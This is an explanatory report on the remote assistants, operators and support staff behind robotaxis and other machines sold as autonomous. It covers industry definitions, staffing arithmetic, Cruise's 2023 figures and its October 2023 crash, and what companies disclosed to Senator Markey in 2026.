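# Remote human help behind robots and services described as autonomous

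## The jobs people do behind autonomous machines

People work out of sight behind most of the machines and services that companies describe as autonomous, such as driverless taxis, delivery robots, uncrewed aircraft and shops without tills. Some steer the machines remotely, some answer their requests for advice, some check their output afterwards, and others charge, clean or tow them. The number of workers varies widely between products, and companies have seldom published it.

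At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty self-driving taxi belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, facing a school bus with flashing red lights and both stop arms out. The car's software sent a person in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The person replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes these events. There was no crash, and five other vehicles passed the same bus.

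The car had driven itself to that spot, but it moved off only after a person replied. This kind of dependence matters well beyond the taxi trade. Governments have always needed police and soldiers who are willing to carry out orders. A ruler might try to escape that need through automated coercion, the use of machines in place of police, guards or soldiers to force people to obey, but would still depend on any people the machines need to advise, drive and repair them. The number of those people then matters a great deal.

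### Kinds of work

Companies use different names for roughly the same work. In *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) found "fleet response" at Waymo, "teleassist" at the driverless-truck company Aurora, "TeleGuidance" at the robotaxi company Zoox and "mobility manager" at Nissan.

The Austin case is an example of remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers a query from a machine or suggests a plan while the machine keeps control of its own movements. Much of the public detail comes from letters that seven companies sent in February and March 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked about their remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of a truck that meets an unusual road closure. A specialist can send information or advice, and the truck's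 automated driving system (the software and hardware that drive a vehicle without a human) acts on it only if it can find a safe way to.

In teleoperation, a person elsewhere controls the machine's movements in real time. For cars, this is also called remote driving. Tesla allows it as a last resort. According to Steakley's letter for Tesla, an operator can take direct control of a robotaxi that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph, so that nobody has to go out to move it.

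Continuous monitoring means that a person watches a machine while it works and has to notice trouble without a prompt. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, describes one such supervisor, who works in a distant office and may have an emergency stop button but no steering wheel. Waymo denies that its staff monitor cars continuously. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) describes agents who respond to specific requests and do not watch any particular car. The difference affects staffing, because one person can answer requests from many machines but continuously watch only a few.

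Other people work with records of past events. After-the-fact review means checking or correcting a system's output once the event is over. Tesla's team leads, for instance, audit a selection of help requests to see whether the right action followed. Data labelling means marking recorded data with the correct answer so that engineers can train software on it. Motional, a robotaxi company with its assistance centre in Las Vegas, turns path plans that its assistants have reviewed into training data. According to Wempe's letter for Motional, unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now. The letter attributes the drop to better lane changing and avoidance. Motional gave no count of interactions, so these shares don't show how much total demand for help has changed.

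Field workers have to be beside the machine to do their jobs. Waymo's cars cannot close their own doors, and Fortune (2026) reports that drivers on Honk, an app for tow-truck operators, have earned as much as $24 for closing one. Towing a stranded car can pay as much as $80.

### The industry's line between assisting and driving

Companies rely heavily on the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definitions of both in J3016, the SAE International engineering standard that sets the levels of driving automation. Remote assistance is the "event-driven provision" of "information or advice" by a remote person when the automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. Remote driving is the "real-time performance of part or all" of the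 dynamic driving task, SAE's term for steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to whatever is on the road. SAE avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of companies that develop such vehicles, built on these definitions in a best practice for remote assistance. AVSC (2023) describes remote assistance as guidance or suggestions "without direct control of the vehicle". The consortium's director, Darcyne Foldenauer, explained its example in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. In it, construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary markings lead onto the shoulder, where the car may not normally drive. The software requests confirmation, an assistant checks the camera images and confirms, and the car follows the markings by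 itself. The AVSC treats remote assistance as separate from monitoring, dispatching and customer support, even when one person does several of these jobs in a shift.

Shi and colleagues offer a sharper test, based on what the vehicle does with a person's input rather than on the operator's equipment. Driving software senses its surroundings, plans a path and then operates the steering, throttle and brakes. A person whose input enters at the sensing or planning stage is assisting, while one whose input goes straight to the controls is driving. An operator with a steering wheel may still only be assisting, since software could treat a turn of the wheel as a suggestion ("go round that object") and work out the manoeuvre itself. By this test the Austin reply was assistance and Tesla's 10 mph mode is driving. Shi and colleagues also hold that an assistant who tells a car to ignore an object it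 has detected must keep watching, because the car may then go where its own collision avoidance is unreliable.

Other authorities draw the line between remote driving and remote assistance differently. BSI (2023), the British standards body, counts any monitoring of the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as remote driving, even if the person never touches a control. Germany has a legal role of "technical supervisor", who may approve or propose manoeuvres but need not watch the vehicle continuously. The vehicle must check every proposal. Shi and colleagues class this role as remote assistance.

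The SAE definitions also don't quite match practice. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that recognising objects is part of the dynamic driving task, which the automated system is supposed to perform in full. A strict reading would therefore not allow an assistant to tell the car what an object is, which is what the person in Novi did.

### Koopman's six roles

Koopman sorts the work into six roles that people can fill on site or remotely, and regards "driver or assistant?" as the wrong question.

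An operator continuously controls at least one function, such as steering. A supervisor watches the automation and must step in when needed, without being asked. A decision-maker does not watch the machine and only answers questions it sends, such as whether a traffic light is red or green. A responder handles situations where normal operation has broken down and there is no simple question to answer. For example, after a Waymo car struck a pupil in Santa Monica, an assistant in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB. People on standby must stay alert enough to take up one of the other roles in time. Koopman's examples range from call-centre pools to the gig workers who close doors. Maintainers charge, clean, repair and calibrate machines, and judge whether they are fit to go out.

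The industry term "remote assistance" covers at least three of these jobs. Waymo's general agents are decision-makers who spend some of their time on standby, while the members of its US-based Event Response Team, which handles collisions and interactions with police, are responders.

Koopman mainly argues that every role carries some responsibility for safety. Decision-makers have a part in the result because their answers can change what the car does; otherwise there would be no point in asking them. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* applies this to an earlier case in San Francisco, where an assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, and a mishap followed involving a vehicle that had the right of way. Nobody was seriously injured.

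The companies reply that the automated system can reject bad advice, and they have evidence that it sometimes does. McNamara's letter for Waymo cites a video in which a car holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. But this kind of check works best against dangers the car can detect itself, and is much weaker when the person gives a wrong answer to a question the software could not settle. For this reason, Koopman remarks in the slides *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026) that the safeguard apparently does not work for school buses. Waymo says that its system resolves most requests before an agent answers, but in Austin the car was stopped before the reply and moving after it. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause in that case.

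When the industry's AVSC document was new, Koopman told AutoVision News that under it "the vehicle itself retains full responsibility for safe operation", and that frequent calls for help were a matter of cost, not safety. But later, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman strongly disagrees with any reading of the document that leaves assistants no role in safety. The later position seems right that assistants can contribute to harm, though that does not settle who should pay for it. Koopman would hold assistants and their employers accountable only as far as they avoidably contributed to the harm.

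### Three counts of people

Reports about these workers often give a number without making clear who is included. Operators on duty are the people at their desks at a given moment. Operators employed are everyone on the payroll for that job, including those who are off shift or on holiday. Support staff are everyone else a fleet needs, such as field crews, mechanics, cleaners, dispatchers and supervisors.

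A hypothetical fleet has 100 robots in service, 25 operators, of whom 5 are on duty at a given moment, and 40 support staff. It has 20 machines per operator on duty, 4 per operator employed, and about 1.5 per employee when support staff are included. All three ratios are correct, so a company or a critic can choose whichever suits its argument. The number of operators on duty is useful for estimating how much attention a machine needs, but it is far smaller than the number of people the organisation has to recruit, pay and retain.

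### The cover factor

The number of operators on duty and the number employed are linked by simple arithmetic. Call one operator position that a company staffs whenever its machines are running a seat. A week has 168 hours, and an employee who works 40 of them covers less than a quarter of it:

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2

A seat staffed day and night must be covered for 168 hours a week. If each employee works 40 hours, that takes 4.2 employees, even with no leave, illness, training or breaks. If leave, illness and training take a tenth of working days, and breaks take half an hour of each eight-hour shift, each employee is at the desk for 33.75 hours a week. The seat then needs 168 ÷ 33.75, or 4.98, employees. This number is the cover factor, and about five is a fair working value.

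The table shows the staffing needed to keep one seat filled around the clock, based on the shifts that four companies described in their letters to Markey. It assumes five shifts a week at Tesla, Waymo and May Mobility, which runs driverless transit vehicles, because their letters do not give a weekly total.

| Company | Shift pattern | Seat hours per employee per week | Employees per seat, nobody absent | Employees per seat, a tenth absent |
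|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, alternating four and three shifts a week | 42 before breaks | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Waymo | Nine hours, each overlapping the next by one | 40 before breaks | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours in the seat, plus breaks | 37.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| May Mobility | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work | 34.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

If Aurora's staff get an hour of breaks in each 12-hour shift and Waymo's get half an hour in each shift, their last figures rise to 4.8 and 5.0. The May Mobility row is hypothetical, since the company describes only daytime shifts, but it shows how much frequent breaks (ten minutes for every 75 worked, plus lunch) raise the number of people needed. The estimate of five people is therefore still reasonable, give or take half a person.

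Staffing one seat around the clock takes about five employees, but a company that leaves desks empty at night needs fewer for each daytime seat. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. It reports roughly 70 agents on duty at any given time, which would mean something like 350 on the payroll if all those seats were staffed around the clock. The company did not give a payroll figure.

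### Hidden, or just not counted in public

"Hidden labour" is a fair description of this work for some products, but it is often wrong for robotaxis, because companies have discussed the work publicly. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compared its remote help to phoning a friend, and Aurora says it has discussed remote assistance publicly since 2019.

Outsiders could not learn how many remote assistants there were or how often the machines needed them. Markey (2026) complained that, except where a few state laws required it, companies had provided little information about how often an operator must step in. The companies' replies did little to change that. Only Waymo said how many people it had on duty, and it withheld its request rate (how often a machine asks a person for help) as a trade secret. May Mobility wrote that it employs "a relatively small number" of assistants. Tesla and Aurora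 named the cities where their assistants work but gave no headcount.

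## Cruise: three staffing figures from 2023

In 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company in San Francisco controlled by General Motors, released the kind of numbers that most companies withheld from Senator Markey in 2026. After a newspaper reported how many workers Cruise had for each car and how often they stepped in, the company responded with its own figures for the help its cars received and the number of cars each remote assistant served. The numbers agree fairly well, and on the most likely reading only about a fifth of the workers supporting the cars were remote assistants. Some critics nevertheless took the numbers as evidence that the cars were hardly autonomous.

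### How the figures came out

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. Then it began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

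Cruise showed journalists a video that left out the dragging, and its staff did not mention the dragging in most of their first briefings to officials. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Fortune (2023) reported within days that Cruise had grounded its whole fleet.

The New York Times published a long account of Cruise in early November 2023. Two short passages on staffing drew much of the attention, and the blog post *Robotaxi Economics* (2023) quotes them. The Times reported that half of Cruise's 400 cars were in San Francisco when driverless operations stopped, and that "a vast operations staff, with 1.5 workers per vehicle" supported "those vehicles". Workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles, according to two people familiar with the company's operations.

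Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, replied on 5 November in a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. CNBC asked for details the next day, and Cruise spokesperson Tiffany Testo supplied more numbers. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* summarises the CNBC report, and a reader's post beneath it reproduces Vogt's comment.

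| Figure | Who gave it | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 workers per vehicle | The Times | "Operations staff", with no list of jobs |
| Help every 2.5 to 5 miles | The Times, from two unnamed people | Interventions by workers |
| Help every 4 to 5 miles | Cruise's spokesperson | Remote assistance sessions, including some that needed no person |
| 2 to 4% of the time | Vogt, then the spokesperson | Share of driverless time with a session open |
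| One assistant for 15 to 20 cars | Cruise's spokesperson | Assistants on duty during driverless operations |

### What a session was

Vogt did not deny the mileage figure but said it measured how often cars opened a session, which they did before it was certain they would need help. He said "many are resolved by the AV [autonomous vehicle] itself before the human even looks". Many others, by his account, were requests for confirmation that took seconds, and some took longer because a person had to guide the car through a tricky spot. The spokesperson disputed only the lower end of the Times's range, saying that by the company's count the interval was four to five miles, not 2.5.

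People therefore helped less often than once every four to five miles. Vogt gave no number for "many", so nobody outside Cruise could tell how much less often.

The Times and Cruise also disagreed about what the assistants did. The Times wrote that staff had to do something to "remotely control" a car that was having problems. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, Testo said that an assistant gave the car "wayfinding intel" and did not control it remotely. Cars typically needed help because of roadworks, detours and objects that the software could not identify. Mathews's *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale* (2024), a Fortune investigation based partly on interviews with 11 former employees and contractors, supports the company's account that this was remote assistance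 rather than remote driving. It describes assistants suggesting routes to cars that were stuck or could not determine how to proceed.

### Whether the figures fit together

If an assistant could go from one session to the next without a gap, one person could serve 25 cars that are each in session 4% of the time (1 ÷ 0.04), or 50 cars at 2%. Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, so its assistants were in session for between 30% (15 × 2%) and 80% (20 × 4%) of their time.

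A similar check supports the mileage figure. Cruise didn't publish an average speed, but 12 mph including stops is a reasonable guess for San Francisco. At that speed a car covers four to five miles in 20 to 25 minutes, and 2 to 4% of that time is 24 to 60 seconds. Sessions would average about that long if most were quick confirmations and a few took several minutes. An assistant with 15 to 20 cars would get a new session every 60 to 100 seconds.

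Cruise also told CNBC that assistants answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds. That is believable for a shared pool of assistants under some combinations of the company's figures, but not all. By Erlang C, the usual formula for call-centre queues, if each of 400 cars is in session 3% of the time and 20 assistants take requests from one queue, about 2% of requests would arrive when every assistant was busy. If each car is in session 4% of the time, about a quarter would. The formula assumes that cars ask for help independently, which they don't always do. Vogt wrote that Cruise overstaffed on purpose to handle "localized bursts" of requests, and that he expected a larger fleet to need fewer assistants per car.

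The remaining figure, 1.5 workers per vehicle, is compatible with one assistant for 15 to 20 cars because it covers a much larger group than the assistants on duty. For 400 cars on the road, Cruise would have needed 20 to 27 seats for assistants. Its control room in Scottsdale, Arizona, ran day and night, and Mathews reports that assistants worked ten hours a day, four days a week. That is 40 hours a week before breaks, so the usual cover factor of about five employees per seat applies, and Cruise would have employed roughly 100 to 135 assistants. At 1.5 workers per vehicle, 400 cars had 600 workers, so the other 465 to 500 must have had other jobs.

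Vogt wrote that he believed the Times's number included people who clean, charge and maintain the cars. According to other accounts, the Scottsdale office also housed customer service, incident management and roadside dispatch, and Cruise had contractors in San Francisco who recovered disabled cars.

The estimate of 100 to 135 assistants may be a little low, since assistants in the same control room also monitored test cars with human drivers. They alerted a supervisor if a driver let go of the wheel or began to blink slowly. Cruise's ratio covered only the driverless cars, and the company did not report how many people monitored the test cars.

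### 400 cars or 200

In the Times's sentence, "those vehicles" could mean all 400 Cruise cars or only the 200 in San Francisco. If it means only the 200, there were 300 workers, and the same arithmetic gives 10 to 14 seats and 50 to 70 assistants.

Fleet size affects the headcount but not the proportions. With one seat for every 15 to 20 cars and five employees per seat, there are 0.25 to 0.33 assistants per car, or 17 to 22% of the 1.5 workers per car.

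A larger problem is that the Times did not say whether it counted all workers on the payroll or only those on shift. Keeping 600 people on shift around the clock would have required about 3,000 operations workers. Cruise had nearly 4,000 employees, including engineers, and an unknown number of contractors. The figure is therefore much more likely to be a payroll count, but because of the contractors, a count of workers on shift can't be ruled out.

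The number of cars is also uncertain. After a collision with a fire truck in August 2023, the DMV told Cruise to halve its robotaxi fleet, and on 2 November the company recalled 950 vehicles (Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*). The recall presumably included cars that were not carrying passengers, and a fleet of 400 seldom has every car on the road at once. The seat numbers above are therefore closer to a maximum than to an average for a fleet of that size.

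### A concealed weakness or ordinary practice

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has been sceptical of driverless cars since 2016, took the Times's figures as a sign that Cruise's technology was far weaker than advertised. His article *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?* compares Cruise with the blood-testing company whose founder promised a technology that did not work. Marcus said the roboticist Rodney Brooks was perhaps the first to notice the mileage figure, and agreed with him that the word "autonomous" barely applied to such cars. Marcus argued that no commercial product could make a profit if remote operators stepped in that often. Missy Cummings, a safety expert, told him that remote operators could be "the dark secret of ALL self-driving".

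Marcus cautioned that nobody yet knew what the numbers referred to and that the interventions might be minor. But the post described the Times's ratio as "1.5 external operators for every vehicle", which is a misreading if Cruise's figures are right. If every assistant on the payroll is counted, that ratio is between 4.5 and six times too high. The mistake was easy to make, since the Times put the two numbers close together and did not explain what the workers did. Later versions added further errors. The Amalgamated Transit Union (ATU), which represents bus and rail workers and opposes robotaxi projects, correctly wrote of 1.5 "support personnel" per vehicle, but changed the interval between interventions to three to five miles.

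*Robotaxi Economics* makes a better argument, because a wage costs the same whether the worker advises cars or cleans them. The post estimates that an Uber driver earns $144 for an eight-hour day after expenses. A Cruise car cost about $90 a day in depreciation and interest, and 1.5 workers at the Uber driver's rate bring the total to $306, which is $162 more than the driver earns. The weak point is the eight-hour day, because a taxi that runs around the clock needs about five drivers, and replacing them with 1.5 workers would save a lot of money. The post argues that demand for rides is uneven and most of the fleet would stand idle at quiet times. Cruise's public figures don't settle this, because they don't include how many hours a day each car spent carrying passengers.

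Vogt claimed that 2 to 4% was already so low that there wasn't "a huge cost benefit" in reducing it. That was probably true in 2023. If an assistant cost $60,000 a year (an assumption), 100 to 135 of them would cost $6 million to $8 million a year, while General Motors was spending an average of $588 million a quarter on Cruise. It is less obviously true of a company that wants to make money, because the same assumption gives $15,000 to $20,000 a year for each car, about half of what the post estimates for the car itself. Vogt would answer that the ratio improves with scale, but Cruise never got far enough to test that.

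Brad Templeton (2023), in *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?*, agreed with Vogt that the help rate had nothing to do with safety and didn't hurt commercial viability. Koopman also thought the episode should not have been a scandal, since other companies relied on frequent human help too, and had good reason to. But Koopman did not defend the industry's language, and regards the people whom Cruise and Waymo called remote operators as drivers in practice. Koopman also thinks it delusional to expect a complete end to human oversight on a scale of millions of vehicles within a year.

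On staffing, the stronger argument is that Cruise followed ordinary practice. The assistants were no secret, and Marcus had discussed them on a podcast, though Cruise gave its own request rate only after the Times had printed one. Cruise did not answer the critics' central question of how the cars would have behaved with no assistant to ask. To answer it, Cruise would have had to publish what happened in the sessions, such as how often an assistant overruled the car's plan.

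### The assistants on the night of 2 October

None of the staffing figures explains the collision that set off the dispute, because the car did not wait for a remote assistant before moving again. It stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman and moved off about a twentieth of a second later. According to Koopman's reconstruction, assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging her. The dragging ended at 8.8 seconds. Even an assistant who met Cruise's three-second standard would have been too late to keep the car from moving off.

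Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical cause, traced the movement to the car's software misclassifying a frontal collision as a side collision. The software was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognize this because of an error in its map.

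Koopman thinks the car should at least have needed an assistant's approval before it moved, and suspects that complaints about stranded Cruise cars blocking traffic had encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly. The follow-up paper *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) repeats that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. A low request rate is not in itself a sign of safety, since Cruise's software never made the request that might have prevented the dragging in the company's worst accident.

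If the car had waited, an assistant in Scottsdale would have had to decide from slightly delayed video whether it could safely move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman describes this as one of several questions that go beyond advice and amount to life-and-death driving decisions.

It is still unclear what the remote assistants saw that night. Cruise commissioned a second inquiry from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but only to establish what Cruise had told regulators. They left the safety of its operations to people with engineering expertise. Exponent also excluded Cruise's wider safety systems, and neither firm studied the assistants' work separately.

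Quinn Emanuel reported little about the assistants, all of it from notes that a Cruise employee took in interviews on 10 and 12 October. One assistant had seen the woman "flung onto hood" and could hear the bumps. Another had seen the car already pulling over. The law firm learned of these two only after Cruise's mass layoff in December. One then declined an interview and the other didn't reply. An assistant who was on shift that evening told Mathews that nobody at Cruise had ever asked about the incident.

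According to the notes, one assistant saw and heard the impact and another saw the car move afterwards. The notes don't record that anybody in Scottsdale realised the woman was underneath, so they don't fully support Koopman's conclusion that the assistants seemed to know of the dragging almost at once. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, asked Cruise the next day whether a remote assistant could have known she was there. Quinn Emanuel's inquiry could not establish exactly what the assistants saw.

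Koopman found no sign that the assistants, or anyone else at Cruise, called the emergency services. A bystander called them two minutes after the crash. When rescuers arrived, they used the car's communication link to ask the assistants to keep the car still. Cruise's first severity rating followed the assistants' label of "minor collision", and the company did not raise it to the highest level until 11:31 p.m. Quinn Emanuel criticised Cruise for not speaking to the assistants sooner, since they are the first to see an accident.

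Smith (2024) describes another limit of the legal inquiry in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*. The inquiry's clients were both Cruise and General Motors, but its report includes nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

### What became of Cruise

Vogt resigned in November 2023. With no cars to help, the assistants in Scottsdale spent their shifts reviewing and labelling thousands of video clips. Cruise then cut about 900 jobs, 24% of its employees, and later let many of its contractors go.

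Cruise returned to the roads in 2024 with far more people per car than before. Mathews reported in May that it would test its cars in Phoenix with a human driver in each. Fortune (2024) reported that by October some of its cars in Houston had nobody behind the wheel, but a safety driver sat in the front passenger seat with controls to stop the car. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

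## Waymo and Tesla: what companies told the US Senate

Cruise released its staffing figures only after a newspaper had printed some. The next large disclosure came in early 2026. On 3 February, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of the company's remote assistants worked in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

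The companies replied between 17 February and 26 March, and Senator Edward J. Markey's staff sent follow-up questions. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, lists five findings. No company would disclose how often its assistants intervene. Of the seven companies, only Waymo had assistants overseas, and only Waymo had a large share of assistants without a US driver's licence. Communication delays varied widely. Every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the school bus case in Austin cast doubt on that.

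### The missing request rate

The companies did not disclose how often their vehicles request remote help. Waymo called its rate a trade secret. May Mobility wrote that companies measure the rate differently, so the numbers "could be misleading". Aurora replied only that the frequency varies. Tesla did not answer the question, nor those about communication delays, crashes in which remote assistance had played a part, and internal rules such as the number of vehicles per operator.

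McNamara also argued in Waymo's letter that the raw number of requests was "not material" to judging the software, because the software settles the vast majority before an agent answers. Cruise's Kyle Vogt had made the same point in 2023. This is a fair objection to counting every request, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the car's plan. That figure would exclude requests the software settled alone, and Waymo withheld it too.

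Motional came closest to describing a trend. It said unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. These percentages don't show how much the total changed. If Motional had 100 interactions in 2022 and the ten that weren't about obstacles stayed constant, the total would now be about 11, but if other kinds of request grew, the total may not have fallen at all.

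The table shows what the companies did disclose about where their assistants work, how long a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and assistant, and whether a person can drive the vehicle remotely.

| Company | Where assistants work | One-way delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | No |
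| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 milliseconds to the assistant, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 milliseconds | No |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad | No, apart from an unused 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst | No |

### How a Waymo car gets advice

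According to McNamara's letter, Waymo's software sends a request for help when it encounters an ambiguous scene, sometimes even if it could confidently proceed without it. The system then matches the request with an available agent who has passed the certification test for that type of task. Tasks range from checking whether the cabin is empty or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

The agent reviews the scene and enters an answer, on average within "a matter of seconds" of the car's request. The car keeps making its own driving decisions in the meantime. If the answer arrives before the software has resolved the situation itself, the software can use it, delay acting on it or reject it. The agent then returns to a shared pool and waits for a request from any car in the fleet, so when one city is quiet, agents can help cars in another.

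Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time. It withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, and all agents must recertify every six months. Koopman had warned of a hypothetical badly paid assistant, working against a call-centre timer, who would find it easiest to press "proceed". Timing agents could create some of that pressure, although the penalty for mistakes gives them a reason to be careful.

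In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, spent several days at one of the centres, and confirmed that Waymo followed the AVSC's best practice. The audit is useful evidence that the agents advise and don't drive, but the best practice came from a group of companies that develop these vehicles.

The Event Response Team, the US-based agents who handle collisions, also has a tool that is Waymo's closest equivalent to remote driving. If a car stops in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, the team can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says it has never used this tool outside training.

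All the companies say that their vehicles are safe without a remote assistant. They mean that a vehicle can stop or pull over if nobody answers, not that it can finish the trip. Motional's cars stay where they are if remote advice cannot resolve a problem, and the company may send a field crew. Zoox monitors its assistants' workload and may reduce the number of robotaxis available if they are overloaded.

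### What 70 agents can cover

Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time, 3,000 vehicles, and more than 400,000 rides and four million miles a week. These numbers allow a rough estimate of each agent's workload.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per agent on duty | 3,000 ÷ 70 | 43 |
| Agent-hours per week | 70 × 168 | 11,760 |
| Trips per agent-hour | 400,000 ÷ 11,760 | 34 |
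| Miles per agent-hour | 4,000,000 ÷ 11,760 | 340 |
| Agents employed, at five per seat | 70 × 5 | 350 |
| Vehicles per agent employed | 3,000 ÷ 350 | 8.6 |

Waymo keeps its ratio of operators to vehicles confidential, so the figure of 43 comes from dividing two numbers it published. It is an upper bound on vehicles per operator, because some of the 3,000 vehicles are always charging, under repair or parked. Four million miles a week at an average of 12 mph including stops, the guess used above for Cruise, is equivalent to about 2,000 cars moving around the clock, or 28 per operator. If freeway trips raise the average to 15 mph, the result is about 1,600 cars, or 23 per operator. Cars waiting for a passenger are also in service, so counting them would raise both estimates somewhat.

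Miles are also the fairest basis for comparing Waymo with Cruise, which had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars in driverless operation. At 12 mph, those cars would cover 180 to 240 miles in an hour. Waymo's cars cover 340 miles per agent in the same time, which is 1.4 to 1.9 times as many. This is a real improvement, but smaller than the ratio of 43 cars per agent suggests. The improvement may be slightly understated, since Waymo's 70 agents include the Event Response Team, some of whose work Cruise gave to other staff.

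Trips are a poorer measure because cars also need help when they are empty, as the one in Austin was. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Waymo withheld its request rate, but the published figures also limit how high it could be. An agent who covers 340 miles in an hour can spend at most 10.6 seconds per mile (3,600 ÷ 340). At 12 mph a mile takes five minutes, so agents could attend to each car for at most 3.5% of its driving time on average. The true share must be lower because agents cannot be busy every second.

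But even if agents spent only half their time on requests, and each took 30 seconds, they would answer one for every 5.7 miles driven. With ten-second requests, they would answer one for every 1.9 miles. Cruise's cars opened a session every four to five miles, and not all of those needed a person. Waymo says it has materially reduced requests per mile, which is plausible, but its staffing figures don't show that its cars need less help than Cruise's did.

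The estimate of 350 employees also covers only the agents. McNamara described them as a relatively small portion of the staff who support the fleet. McNamara also listed test drivers, mechanics, electricians, service specialists, security guards and facilities managers, but gave no total. At Cruise's ratio of 1.5 workers per car, Waymo's 3,000 vehicles would require 4,500 workers, about 13 times the number of agents, though a larger fleet may well need fewer people per car.

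Waymo's fleet has grown since February. A recall in November 2026 covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The February count of agents appears to be the latest Waymo has published. If Waymo still had one agent on duty for every 43 vehicles, it would now have about 105 on duty and employ about 520. If it still had only 70 on duty, each would cover 64 vehicles.

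### Agents in the Philippines

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, or roughly 35 seats and 175 employees on the estimate above. Waymo supervises them through contractors. They need a valid Philippine driver's licence, a clean driving record, and English at level B2 (upper intermediate on the European scale) or better. They train on the road rules of the places where the cars drive and leave the most complex cases to the American team.

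Markey called the practice risky, as did Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Carter had asked the Transportation Department to investigate the operators in the Philippines on grounds of road safety and national security.

Waymo argued in its letter that delay depends more on network routes than on physical distance, since its centres in Arizona and Michigan have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office objected that, by Waymo's own figures, a signal takes two-thirds longer to reach its overseas agents than its domestic ones.

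The extra tenth of a second probably matters little for remote assistance, because an agent takes seconds to answer. At 25 mph a car travels about 5.5 feet in 150 milliseconds, 9 feet in 250, and 110 feet in three seconds. No agent anywhere could steer it away from a sudden danger, so the car must be able to do that by itself. Delay matters much more for remote driving. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that neither research nor a federal standard has identified a similar threshold for remote assistance.

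The objection about driver's licences is stronger, because assistants have to interpret American signs and signals. But the school bus case, which Markey's office used to illustrate the danger, does not support a link with offshoring. In its report, the office asked whether the agent lacked a US licence or had received outdated information over a slow connection. The NTSB reported that the agent was in Novi, Michigan, and the car was stationary when it sent the question.

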